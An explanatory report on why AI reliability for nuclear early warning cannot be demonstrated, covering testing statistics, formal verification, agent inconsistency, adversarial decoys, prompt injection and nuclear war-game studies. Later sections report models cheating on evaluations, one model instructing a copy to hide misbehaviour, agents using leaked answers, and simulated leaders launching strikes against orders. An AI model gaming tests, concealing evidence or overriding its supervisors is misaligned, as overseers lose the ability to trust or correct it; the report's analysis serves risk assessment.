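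They also examined reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will become from how its failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding them takes far too long. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

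The one exception is systems that seldom have to decide anything. It matters more for nuclear warning than for aircraft, whose flight-control computers handle ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had one input a day, and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be only 1.3 years.

Suppose a program advised a leader once a year on whether an alarm was real, and was allowed to be wrong in no more than one case in a million. Showing that it met this limit would take three million tests without an error. At a tenth of a second each, they would take three and a half days. Engineers can also run many copies of a program at once in a data centre, so computing time may no longer be much of an obstacle. It is harder to find three million different cases that resemble real ones, and to know the right answer to each.

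### What other evidence can add

People rarely judge a system on test results alone. They also consider who built it and how, and whether similar systems have worked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether such knowledge could make up for the missing tests. They concluded that for the most critical software, the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate.

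Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence, helps to explain why. Take someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, in the sense that every rate seems equally likely. After the system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another ten without failing, though it has a 99% chance of getting through the next five weeks.

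A stronger initial belief that a program is reliable leads to a more favourable conclusion, but the tests may contribute little to it. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a program fails once in a billion uses, and otherwise thinks it fails once in 10,000. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the expert can be more than 99% sure of the one-in-a-billion rate. But if the expert's alternative had been one failure in a million, the same tests would have raised that confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. The tests can rule out a bad program, but almost all the confidence that it fails only once in a billion uses comes from what the expert believed beforehand.

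Physics can justify such a belief about a warhead's weak link, but nobody has a comparable theory of software mistakes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as software structure, because current methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

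Society has sometimes accepted critical software without proof that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* reports that authorities certified the Airbus A320, which relies on computers to fly, although a British regulator said that nobody could fully verify its software. This is a fair objection to demanding such proof before using any system. But airliners build up a record in service. If a fleet flew 300 million hours without a crash caused by its software, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 100 million hours, within a factor of ten of the requirement. A system for judging nuclear attacks would have no such record unless there were attacks.

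### Tests without real attacks

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same mix of situations as real use. Patriot's clock passed its tests because they lasted hours rather than days. Matching tests to real use is much harder for nuclear warning, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from.

The shortage of data is less severe for false alarms than for missed attacks. Every hour of peacetime sensor readings is a real example of no attack, so engineers can run new software on old recordings and count its false alarms. But the recordings are far too short to show that false alarms are rare enough. With the base rate of one attack in a million hours used earlier, a single sensor's alarm would mean a 90% chance of attack only if false alarms came no more than once in nine million hours. Showing that would take 27 million hours of recordings without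 a false alarm, or about 3,100 years. Recordings from one satellite position since the early 1970s would cover little more than 50 years. They would also include few severe crises, when false alarms would do the most harm.

To show that a system misses fewer than one attack in a hundred, testers would need data on about 300 realistic attacks without a miss, and they have none. They have data on many single launches, from missile tests, space flights and conventional wars, so they can measure fairly well how often a satellite detects a rocket plume. But that data doesn't show how the whole warning system would perform during a large attack by an opponent who was also jamming radars and destroying satellites.

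Simulations have to fill this gap. The people who build them decide how many missiles the enemy fires, how the decoys look to a sensor and which radars fail first. Even with good intelligence, they are guessing, and a million simulated attacks can all depend on the same wrong guess. Suppose they leave out a kind of attack that accounts for 1% of the attacks that might happen, and the software would miss half of these. Its true miss rate would be at least 0.5%. After three million simulations without a miss, the rule of three would suggest a rate below one in a million, which would be at least 5,000 times too low.

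If the Soviet designers had built a simulator, they would probably have left out the alignment of Sun, clouds and satellite that caused their system's false alarm in 1983, because they thought the orbit they had chosen prevented problems with reflected sunlight.

Human-run warning has not been proven extremely reliable either. The United States has had early-warning radars for 66 years and has never launched a missile because of a false alarm, but by the rule of three this only shows that the yearly chance of such a launch is below about 4.5%. But people have a record of catching actual false alarms in peacetime, which a new AI system would not.

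### Why a second system helps less than it seems

Combining two systems can reduce the number of tests needed. For each system, 30,000 tests without a failure could support the claim that it fails only once in 10,000 uses. If the two also fail independently, both will fail together only once in 100 million uses, a rate that would take 300 million tests to show directly.

Now suppose that a share s of each system's failures has a cause that also defeats the other. Then

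P(both fail) ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

If p is one in 10,000 and s is one tenth, the first term is one in 100,000 and the second term is less than a thousandth of that. Adding the second system therefore makes failure ten times rarer, rather than the 10,000 times rarer it would be if the two systems failed independently.

Shared failures can ruin the advantage of having two sensors. In the earlier peacetime example, the chance of a real attack was 99% when a satellite and a radar both gave an alarm, assuming their false alarms were unrelated. If a tenth of those false alarms had a common cause, the chance would be only about 9%. It would stay at 90% or above only if no more than about one false alarm in a thousand had a common cause.

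Computer scientists once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of them give. Knight and Leveson tested this hope on a simplified missile-defence problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million cases.

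The versions were individually quite good, failing on average in seven cases out of 10,000. But in 1,255 cases at least two of them failed together. Independent failures at that average rate would have produced about 170 such cases at most. The experiment ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed this. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

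The students could make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some inputs are harder than others and different programmers tend to go wrong on the hard ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails once in 10,000 inputs. Two programs written separately fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 100,000, which is the same rate as in the example where a tenth of failures had a shared cause.

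In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that extra versions still improve on a single version. It is hard to show by how much. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they took this as evidence that the programs fail independently, they would overestimate the combined system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

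Language models have made the extra versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the approach again. But if one model writes every version, the versions may well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students. Using sensors that work on different physical principles is a better way to make failures independent, provided that a single program does not interpret all their readings.

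### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification avoids the problem of counting tests. An engineer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid steps, confirms the proof. The process used to take experts years, so very few programs were verified.

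AI has reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale of the work.

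According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the existing tests into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not cause crashes under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on trusting the compiler. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing could easily run for years without hitting such a case.

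Claude does not need to be reliable for this to work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. This could be a good use for AI around nuclear weapons, since language models could help to verify conventional software without having any part in running it.

Theorem is also trying to combine proof with testing. Under the rule of three, ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. Theorem says the computing effort for its "fractional proof" method grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity, so each tenfold increase in rarity would add about the same amount of work. The method still needs a precise statement of what counts as a bug.

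Proofs also depend on assumptions about the software and hardware a program runs on. The 123 libraries' guarantees cover single-threaded programs on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified compression program. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors, but the tester found a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that the proof had not covered.

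Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue from experience in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. A recent experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a specification helps. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a Claude model looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself.

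### Why a proof about software cannot identify an attack

Formal verification might have prevented the Patriot failure at Dhahran. If an engineer had thought to require that the computed time stay within a millisecond of the true time, however long the battery ran, the attempt to prove this would have failed and revealed the error. A proof about the software would not have prevented the alarms of June 1980, because such proofs normally assume that the computer's chips work.

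A proof that the Soviet software met its specification might not have prevented the 1983 false alarm. Suppose the software had been proved to report a launch when, and only when, the infrared readings met certain conditions. Sunlight reflected from clouds could still have met those conditions, and the software would then have reported a launch, as specified.

A leader needs to know whether there is an attack when the software reports one. The proof would establish this only if the readings met R in an attack and at no other time. Studying the code can't show whether they do, because that depends on clouds, rocket engines and the enemy's decoys. It takes observations, and realistic cases are scarce here too.

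A further difficulty with machine learning is that engineers often use it when they cannot write down R. Nobody can define exactly, in terms of pixels, which images show a missile. Engineers can still prove that a network has certain narrower properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. This was possible because each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took only a few physical quantities, such as distance and heading, as inputs. A similar proof might be practical for a small network that assigns interceptors to tracks, though it would assume that the tracks were correct.

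### DARPA's search for guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, has had some success with formal methods for conventional software. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes an experiment in which researchers used these methods to build software for a helicopter's flight-control computer and invited expert hackers to break in. The hackers repeatedly tried to take control and failed.

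Learned systems are harder to guarantee. One of DARPA's approaches, under its Assured Autonomy programme announced in 2017, was to support work on monitoring such systems while they run. In one project, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft along a runway while conventional software watched for signs of trouble and could slow or stop the aircraft. Engineers had to prove only that the monitor would step in soon enough, not that the network was always right. This design is sensible for a taxiing aircraft because stopping is usually safe. It would help much less in early warning, where there is no equivalent safe state.

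DARPA took on the more general problem in 2024 with a programme called AI Quantified. It aims to find out whether mathematics, combined with better measurement of AI systems, can guarantee what a system will be able to do. The programme covers whole classes of problems as well as individual ones, so success could reduce the number of cases testers have to try one by one.

Statistical guarantees usually assume, as the rule of three does, that future cases will resemble those already measured. Other guarantees hold for every input within a range that someone has to choose. Either kind could be valuable in defence against small missile attacks, because engineers can describe the expected conditions and check at least some of them in flight tests. For a large nuclear attack, they would have to assume the conditions and could not check that assumption with any mathematical guarantee.

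## How current AI systems fail: inconsistency, unfamiliar inputs and deception

Nobody can run enough tests to show that an AI system would misjudge an attack less than once in a million cases. Finding failures takes far fewer tests, because current systems often fail more than once in a hundred tries. Even language models that can write machine-checked proofs about software can complete a routine customer-service request on one run and fail the same request on the next. A proof checker will catch errors in a proof, but a warning centre has no equivalent tool for checking whether an attack is under way.

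### The same task, run five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents, which are language models set up to use tools, get different outcomes when they repeat a task. They tested 15 agents built on models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and each agent attempted every task five times. One set of 165 tasks asked questions that required web searches and reading files. The other set simulated an airline's customer-service desk, but 24 of its 50 tasks contained errors, so the researchers used only the remaining 26. They turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, but other sources of variation remained, such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers.

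If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent can therefore be consistent and bad. The weakest one completed 17% of the tasks but scored 0.80, because it usually failed on every run.

The table uses scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results. On each measure, 1 is perfect.

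| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Most accurate agent | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 | Little |
| Accuracy kept when someone rewords the request | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Modest improvement |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Most were already near 1 |
| Stated confidence matches accuracy | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 | Clear improvement |
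| More confident in successes than in failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 | Better at customer service, but not at research questions |
| Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Clear improvement |

An average consistency of 0.87 means that the outcome varied between runs on 14% to 20% of the tasks, because over five runs a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the rest and 0.04 if two do. For the least consistent agent, the outcome varied on 47% to 70% of the tasks. Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of releases, but consistency hardly improved, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ in more ways.

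Engineers could remove some of this variation by running a frozen model on fixed hardware, so that identical inputs always gave identical outputs. That would not make the model dependable, because real situations are never quite identical. Rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced some agents' accuracy by almost a quarter.

During a missile warning, inconsistency would be most harmful when command posts compare information. In June 1980, officers recognised a false alarm partly because different posts were receiving different numbers. If each post used a language model to interpret the same sensor data, and the models were known to disagree occasionally for no reason, a disagreement would no longer be a clear sign of a fault.

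### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from the models' own performance, found a similar drop for the leading models of early 2026, from about two hours at 50% to about 40 minutes at 80%.

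Neither figure is close to what a nuclear warning system would need. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation explains that it does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. GPT-5's two figures nevertheless allow a rough extrapolation. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

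where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the curve kept its shape, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of under two seconds.

The same formula gives some reason for optimism, because a longer horizon also makes failure rarer on short tasks. A horizon ten times longer would cut the failure rate on half-minute tasks by a factor of about six. Cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million would require a horizon about 80,000 times longer, or a little over 16 doublings. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and at that pace the increase would take between nine and ten years. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a region where nobody has data, so it suggests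 little more than that a few more years of ordinary progress may not be enough.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If each run had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So running a model several times and taking the majority answer will often repeat the mistake, much as the students' missile-defence programs failed together on hard inputs. Clustering could help operators learn which tasks to keep away from the model, but only if the tasks in service resembled those in the tests.

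Warning officers also need to know whether a system becomes less reliable during a long watch. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot show that an AI system becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, although some analysts have inferred this from them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the risk stayed constant or rose within every task. The repeated runs gave no evidence that the risk falls. For several of the strongest models they suggested that it rises, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

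Experiments that lengthen one kind of task give more direct evidence. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's success rate on simulated physical tasks fell from 93% on the shortest version to 7% on the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%. These models are old, and newer ones would probably last longer before failing. Even so, Patriot's clock error is a good reason to test warning software for at least as long as it will run.

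### Inputs unlike the training data

The first AI to handle a missile warning would probably be a classifier that sorts infrared or radar signals, rather than a language model. The main weakness of these classifiers is distribution shift, a difference between the data that engineers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use.

The problem starts in training, when a classifier learns to rely on any difference that separates the labelled examples. If a satellite recorded all the example launches over open sea, for instance, the dark background might distinguish them from other events just as well as the missile's plume. The classifier would then do well on any test that used the same recordings, but might fail to recognise a launch from a snow-covered forest.

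A simple classifier assigns every input to one of the categories it knows, so something entirely new still gets a label, often with a high confidence score. Engineers can add a detector for unusual inputs, but they can only build and test it with examples they have thought of.

An ordinary test can miss this weakness. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared two image classifiers that both identified 76% of the photographs in a standard test. The classifier trained on the standard test's own training photographs was right 33% of the time on household objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places. The other, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, was right 72% of the time.

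Distribution shift has become a smaller problem where data are plentiful and varied, but missile warning has far fewer examples to learn from. If an opponent introduced a missile with an unusually dim plume, the classifier might reject it during satellite detection, the first step, and people further along the chain would receive no alert to question. An unfamiliar but harmless event could cause a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds caused one in the Soviet system in 1983, so the problem is not unique to machine learning.

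### When the opponent designs the input

An opponent can also create an adversarial input, which is an unfamiliar input deliberately made or altered so that an AI system misreads it. In the best-studied case, the attacker edits a digital photograph. A small colour image might consist of about 3,000 numbers, each of which slightly affects the classifier's score. The attacker changes every number by a few per cent, always in the direction that favours the wrong answer. A person sees the same picture, but the small effects add up and the classifier gives a different label.

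Without special training, a classifier's accuracy on such small images can fall from about 95% to almost zero under this kind of attack. Engineers can make it more resistant by including attacked images in its training. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported what was then the best result on a standard test with ten kinds of object, with 94% accuracy on clean images and 74% on attacked ones, up from a previous record of about 71% under attack. They predicted that larger models and more data would eventually raise accuracy on attacked images to around 90%. They estimated that people would score about the same, because some altered images no longer look like the original object. Defences have improved a great deal, but after a decade of research an attacker could still fool the best classifier on about a quarter of the images.

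A country attacking through a missile defence cannot edit the pixels in the defender's sensors. It can, however, build the objects that the sensors look at, and it has years to do so. Suppose engineers train a network to pick out warheads by their radar reflections, temperature and tumbling. They need examples of warheads and decoys, which they get from intelligence, simulations and their own flight tests. The attacker can then exploit the network in two ways:

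- It can build decoys that resemble warheads, so that the network marks too many objects as threats and the defender runs out of interceptors.
- It can disguise the warhead as a decoy, so that the network dismisses it.

An attacker can make a warhead harder to detect by disguising it. The Union of Concerned Scientists and researchers at MIT warned in 2000 that an attacker could hide a warhead in a metal-coated balloon and release it among empty ones. Machine learning could help find the warhead only if the sensors could measure some difference between the balloons, however much data the classifier had been trained on.

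The mistake would occur at the discrimination step, before anyone assigns an interceptor. Suppose, for illustration, that a discriminator had the accuracy of the 2024 image classifier. It would dismiss about 6 in 100 warheads in an ordinary attack and 26 in 100 in an attack designed to fool it. Firing four interceptors at each target would not help, because none would be aimed at the warheads it had dismissed. The defender could instead shoot at every object, but at four interceptors each, the 44 that the United States had in 2021 would cover only 11 objects.

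The defender has some advantages missing from the photograph tests. An attacker cannot try thousands of designs against a secret network and see which ones work. A convincing decoy also needs the right shape for radar, the right temperature for an infrared sensor and the right motion for both. Machine learning may well be better than written rules at combining these clues. But attacks designed for one network often work on another trained on similar data, so secrecy gives only partial protection.

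Researchers have also fooled radar-image classifiers, mostly by altering the recorded image, which is much easier than building a physical object with the same effect. Hardly any measurements of warheads and decoys are public. Pentagon testers have found too little variety in the decoys used in missile-defence tests and simulations. This suggests that training a network on the same material would prepare it for few of the decoys an inventive opponent might use.

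### Confident false statements

Language models can also produce false statements that sound like true ones, an error called confabulation or hallucination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* names this as one of the main risks of using AI in early warning and decision support.

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that ordinary tests encourage confabulation. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. They compared two small models on a test of obscure facts. The older model almost never declined to answer, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer one declined about half the questions, and was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. It gave about two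 thirds fewer wrong answers, but a ranking by accuracy alone would have put the older model first.

Even the lower rate would be far too high in a nuclear warning. A language model preparing the summary for a threat assessment conference might wrongly write that a radar had confirmed the satellite's detection. In the earlier peacetime example, an alarm from one sensor meant a 1% chance of attack, and alarms from two sensors meant 99%. Unless participants checked the radar data themselves, that one false sentence could lead them to believe the chance of attack was 99% when it was 1%.

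False statements would matter less if the model reliably reported low confidence in them. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. In the Princeton tests, each agent rated its confidence after every task. The worst agent's ratings differed from its accuracy by 64 percentage points on average, and the best agent's by seven. Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models.

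But good calibration does not show which answers are wrong. A system that is right on 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the 20 mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues paired each agent's successes with its failures and measured how often the agent had been more confident in the success. The most accurate of the 15 agents was more confident in the success 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The best agent on this measure reached 75%. On research questions, some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An officer deciding whether to dismiss an alarm needs to know whether that particular assessment is sound, and models have improved least at indicating this.

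### Manipulation through text

A language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, and it does not always distinguish between them. An outsider who can get text into the model's input may therefore be able to change what it does. This is known as prompt injection.

In a 2025 public competition described by Andy Zou and colleagues, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 100 attempts. More capable models were not much more resistant.

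Published defences have also proved weaker than first reported. Later that year Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates close to zero. The developers had tested against a fixed set of attacks, as missile-defence testers do when they choose their own decoys.

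The analysis of intelligence reports, foreign broadcasts and diplomatic messages is probably the part of the nuclear chain most exposed to deception, because opponents write some of that material. A planted passage might lead an AI tool to describe a routine exercise as preparation for war. This would be dangerous even if the tool had no connection to a sensor or a weapon, because a leader who thought an attack was more likely would find the next false alarm more convincing. A classified network makes it harder for an attacker to see what works, but the risk remains because analysts use the network partly to read what opponents have written.

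### Models that cheat on their tests

A test is less informative if the system can pass it without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, which is METR's usual method, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

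The Princeton team similarly found that some agents had gone straight to websites hosting copies of the test questions and answers, so the researchers had to block those sites. Agents could do this without intending to deceive, because training rewards whatever raises the score.

The same thing could happen in missile defence, where engineers would have to train and test a network mostly in simulation. If the simulated decoys always separated from the rocket just after the warhead, the network could score perfectly in testing by checking only the order of release. It would then pick the wrong target in a real attack that reversed the order.

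METR also noted signs of concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol, including incidents reported by OpenAI in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse behaviour. It added that if future models appeared much better behaved, they might only have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would then be even weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests, because the rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

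### Do public tests apply to classified systems?

Defenders of military AI can object that these results come from general-purpose models doing office work. A warning system would more likely use a small network built for one task, running on fixed hardware and isolated from the internet.

This objection is strong for some of the failures. A small classifier with fixed weights would give the same output each time it received the same data. It writes no text, so it cannot invent a radar confirmation or follow a planted instruction. The customer-service results are almost irrelevant to a network that sorts infrared flashes.

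Distribution shift and adversarial input cause failures because a system has learned from a limited set of examples. Governments have secret recordings of missile tests and better intelligence about foreign decoys than any university, which should help. But they have no recordings of a nuclear attack, and their adversaries are more capable than someone editing photographs to fool an AI system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military systems to have the same weaknesses as other AI. This is an expectation, not a measured result, but it is reasonable for systems that use the same methods.

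Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies and will probably build tools on those companies' models. Public tests of these models are directly relevant to such decision-support tools, but they are not enough. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing for confabulation on data from the intended use, some of it highly sensitive, and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

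A government may already have run such tests and got better results than the public ones. If so, the claim that nobody has demonstrated AI's reliability would be true only of the public evidence. But fewer people can check secret evidence for mistakes. The Princeton researchers, for example, corrected their published consistency formula after four outside readers noticed that it wrongly gave no credit to tasks with mixed results.

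## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could report every radar reading correctly and still give a leader bad advice. To find out what models would advise, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. The best-known result, which is easy to misread, comes from a King's College London study in which models used nuclear weapons in 95% of their war games.

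### The King's College London tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

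On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and 10 nuclear options. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but showed the models only the descriptions.

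These numbers largely determined who won. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended most on the situation. It reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. The deadline may not be the only reason, because some scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. In one briefing, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he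 cannot fully separate the two effects.

### What the 95% refers to

Payne counts a game as involving tactical nuclear use if either side took an action numbered 450 or above. This happened in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Six of the 30 actions are numbered 450 or above, but two of these are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning. Payne mentions three cases of a strategic threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear weapons may have been used in slightly fewer than 20 games.

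The 95% is also a share of games, not of decisions. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%.

The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11% of the time.

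The post mainly criticises the simulation's accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents in which the program replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Payne states this clearly, but his totals still count both accidents as GPT-5.2's actions. The same rule could also have pushed a few games past the threshold for tactical nuclear use.

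King's College London added to the confusion with *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), which applies the figure to nuclear signalling in its headline but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. The paper supports both statements, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

### Earlier experiments

In the first widely cited experiment of this kind, models used nuclear weapons much less often. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict.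 They tended to start arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 experiment with 12 later models had similar results. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The study's abstract reports considerable agreement between the models and the experts overall, but significant differences in individual actions and strategy. Payne summarises the result more strongly, saying the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

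The models were also poor at imitating different people. Their choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is a good reason not to use simulated teams to predict how real ones would behave.

### Newer tests and attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have published a full replication of Payne's tournament. The nearest attempt is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by the wargaming specialists League and Dawson. They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times,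 so the results are suggestive at best.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22% of answers.

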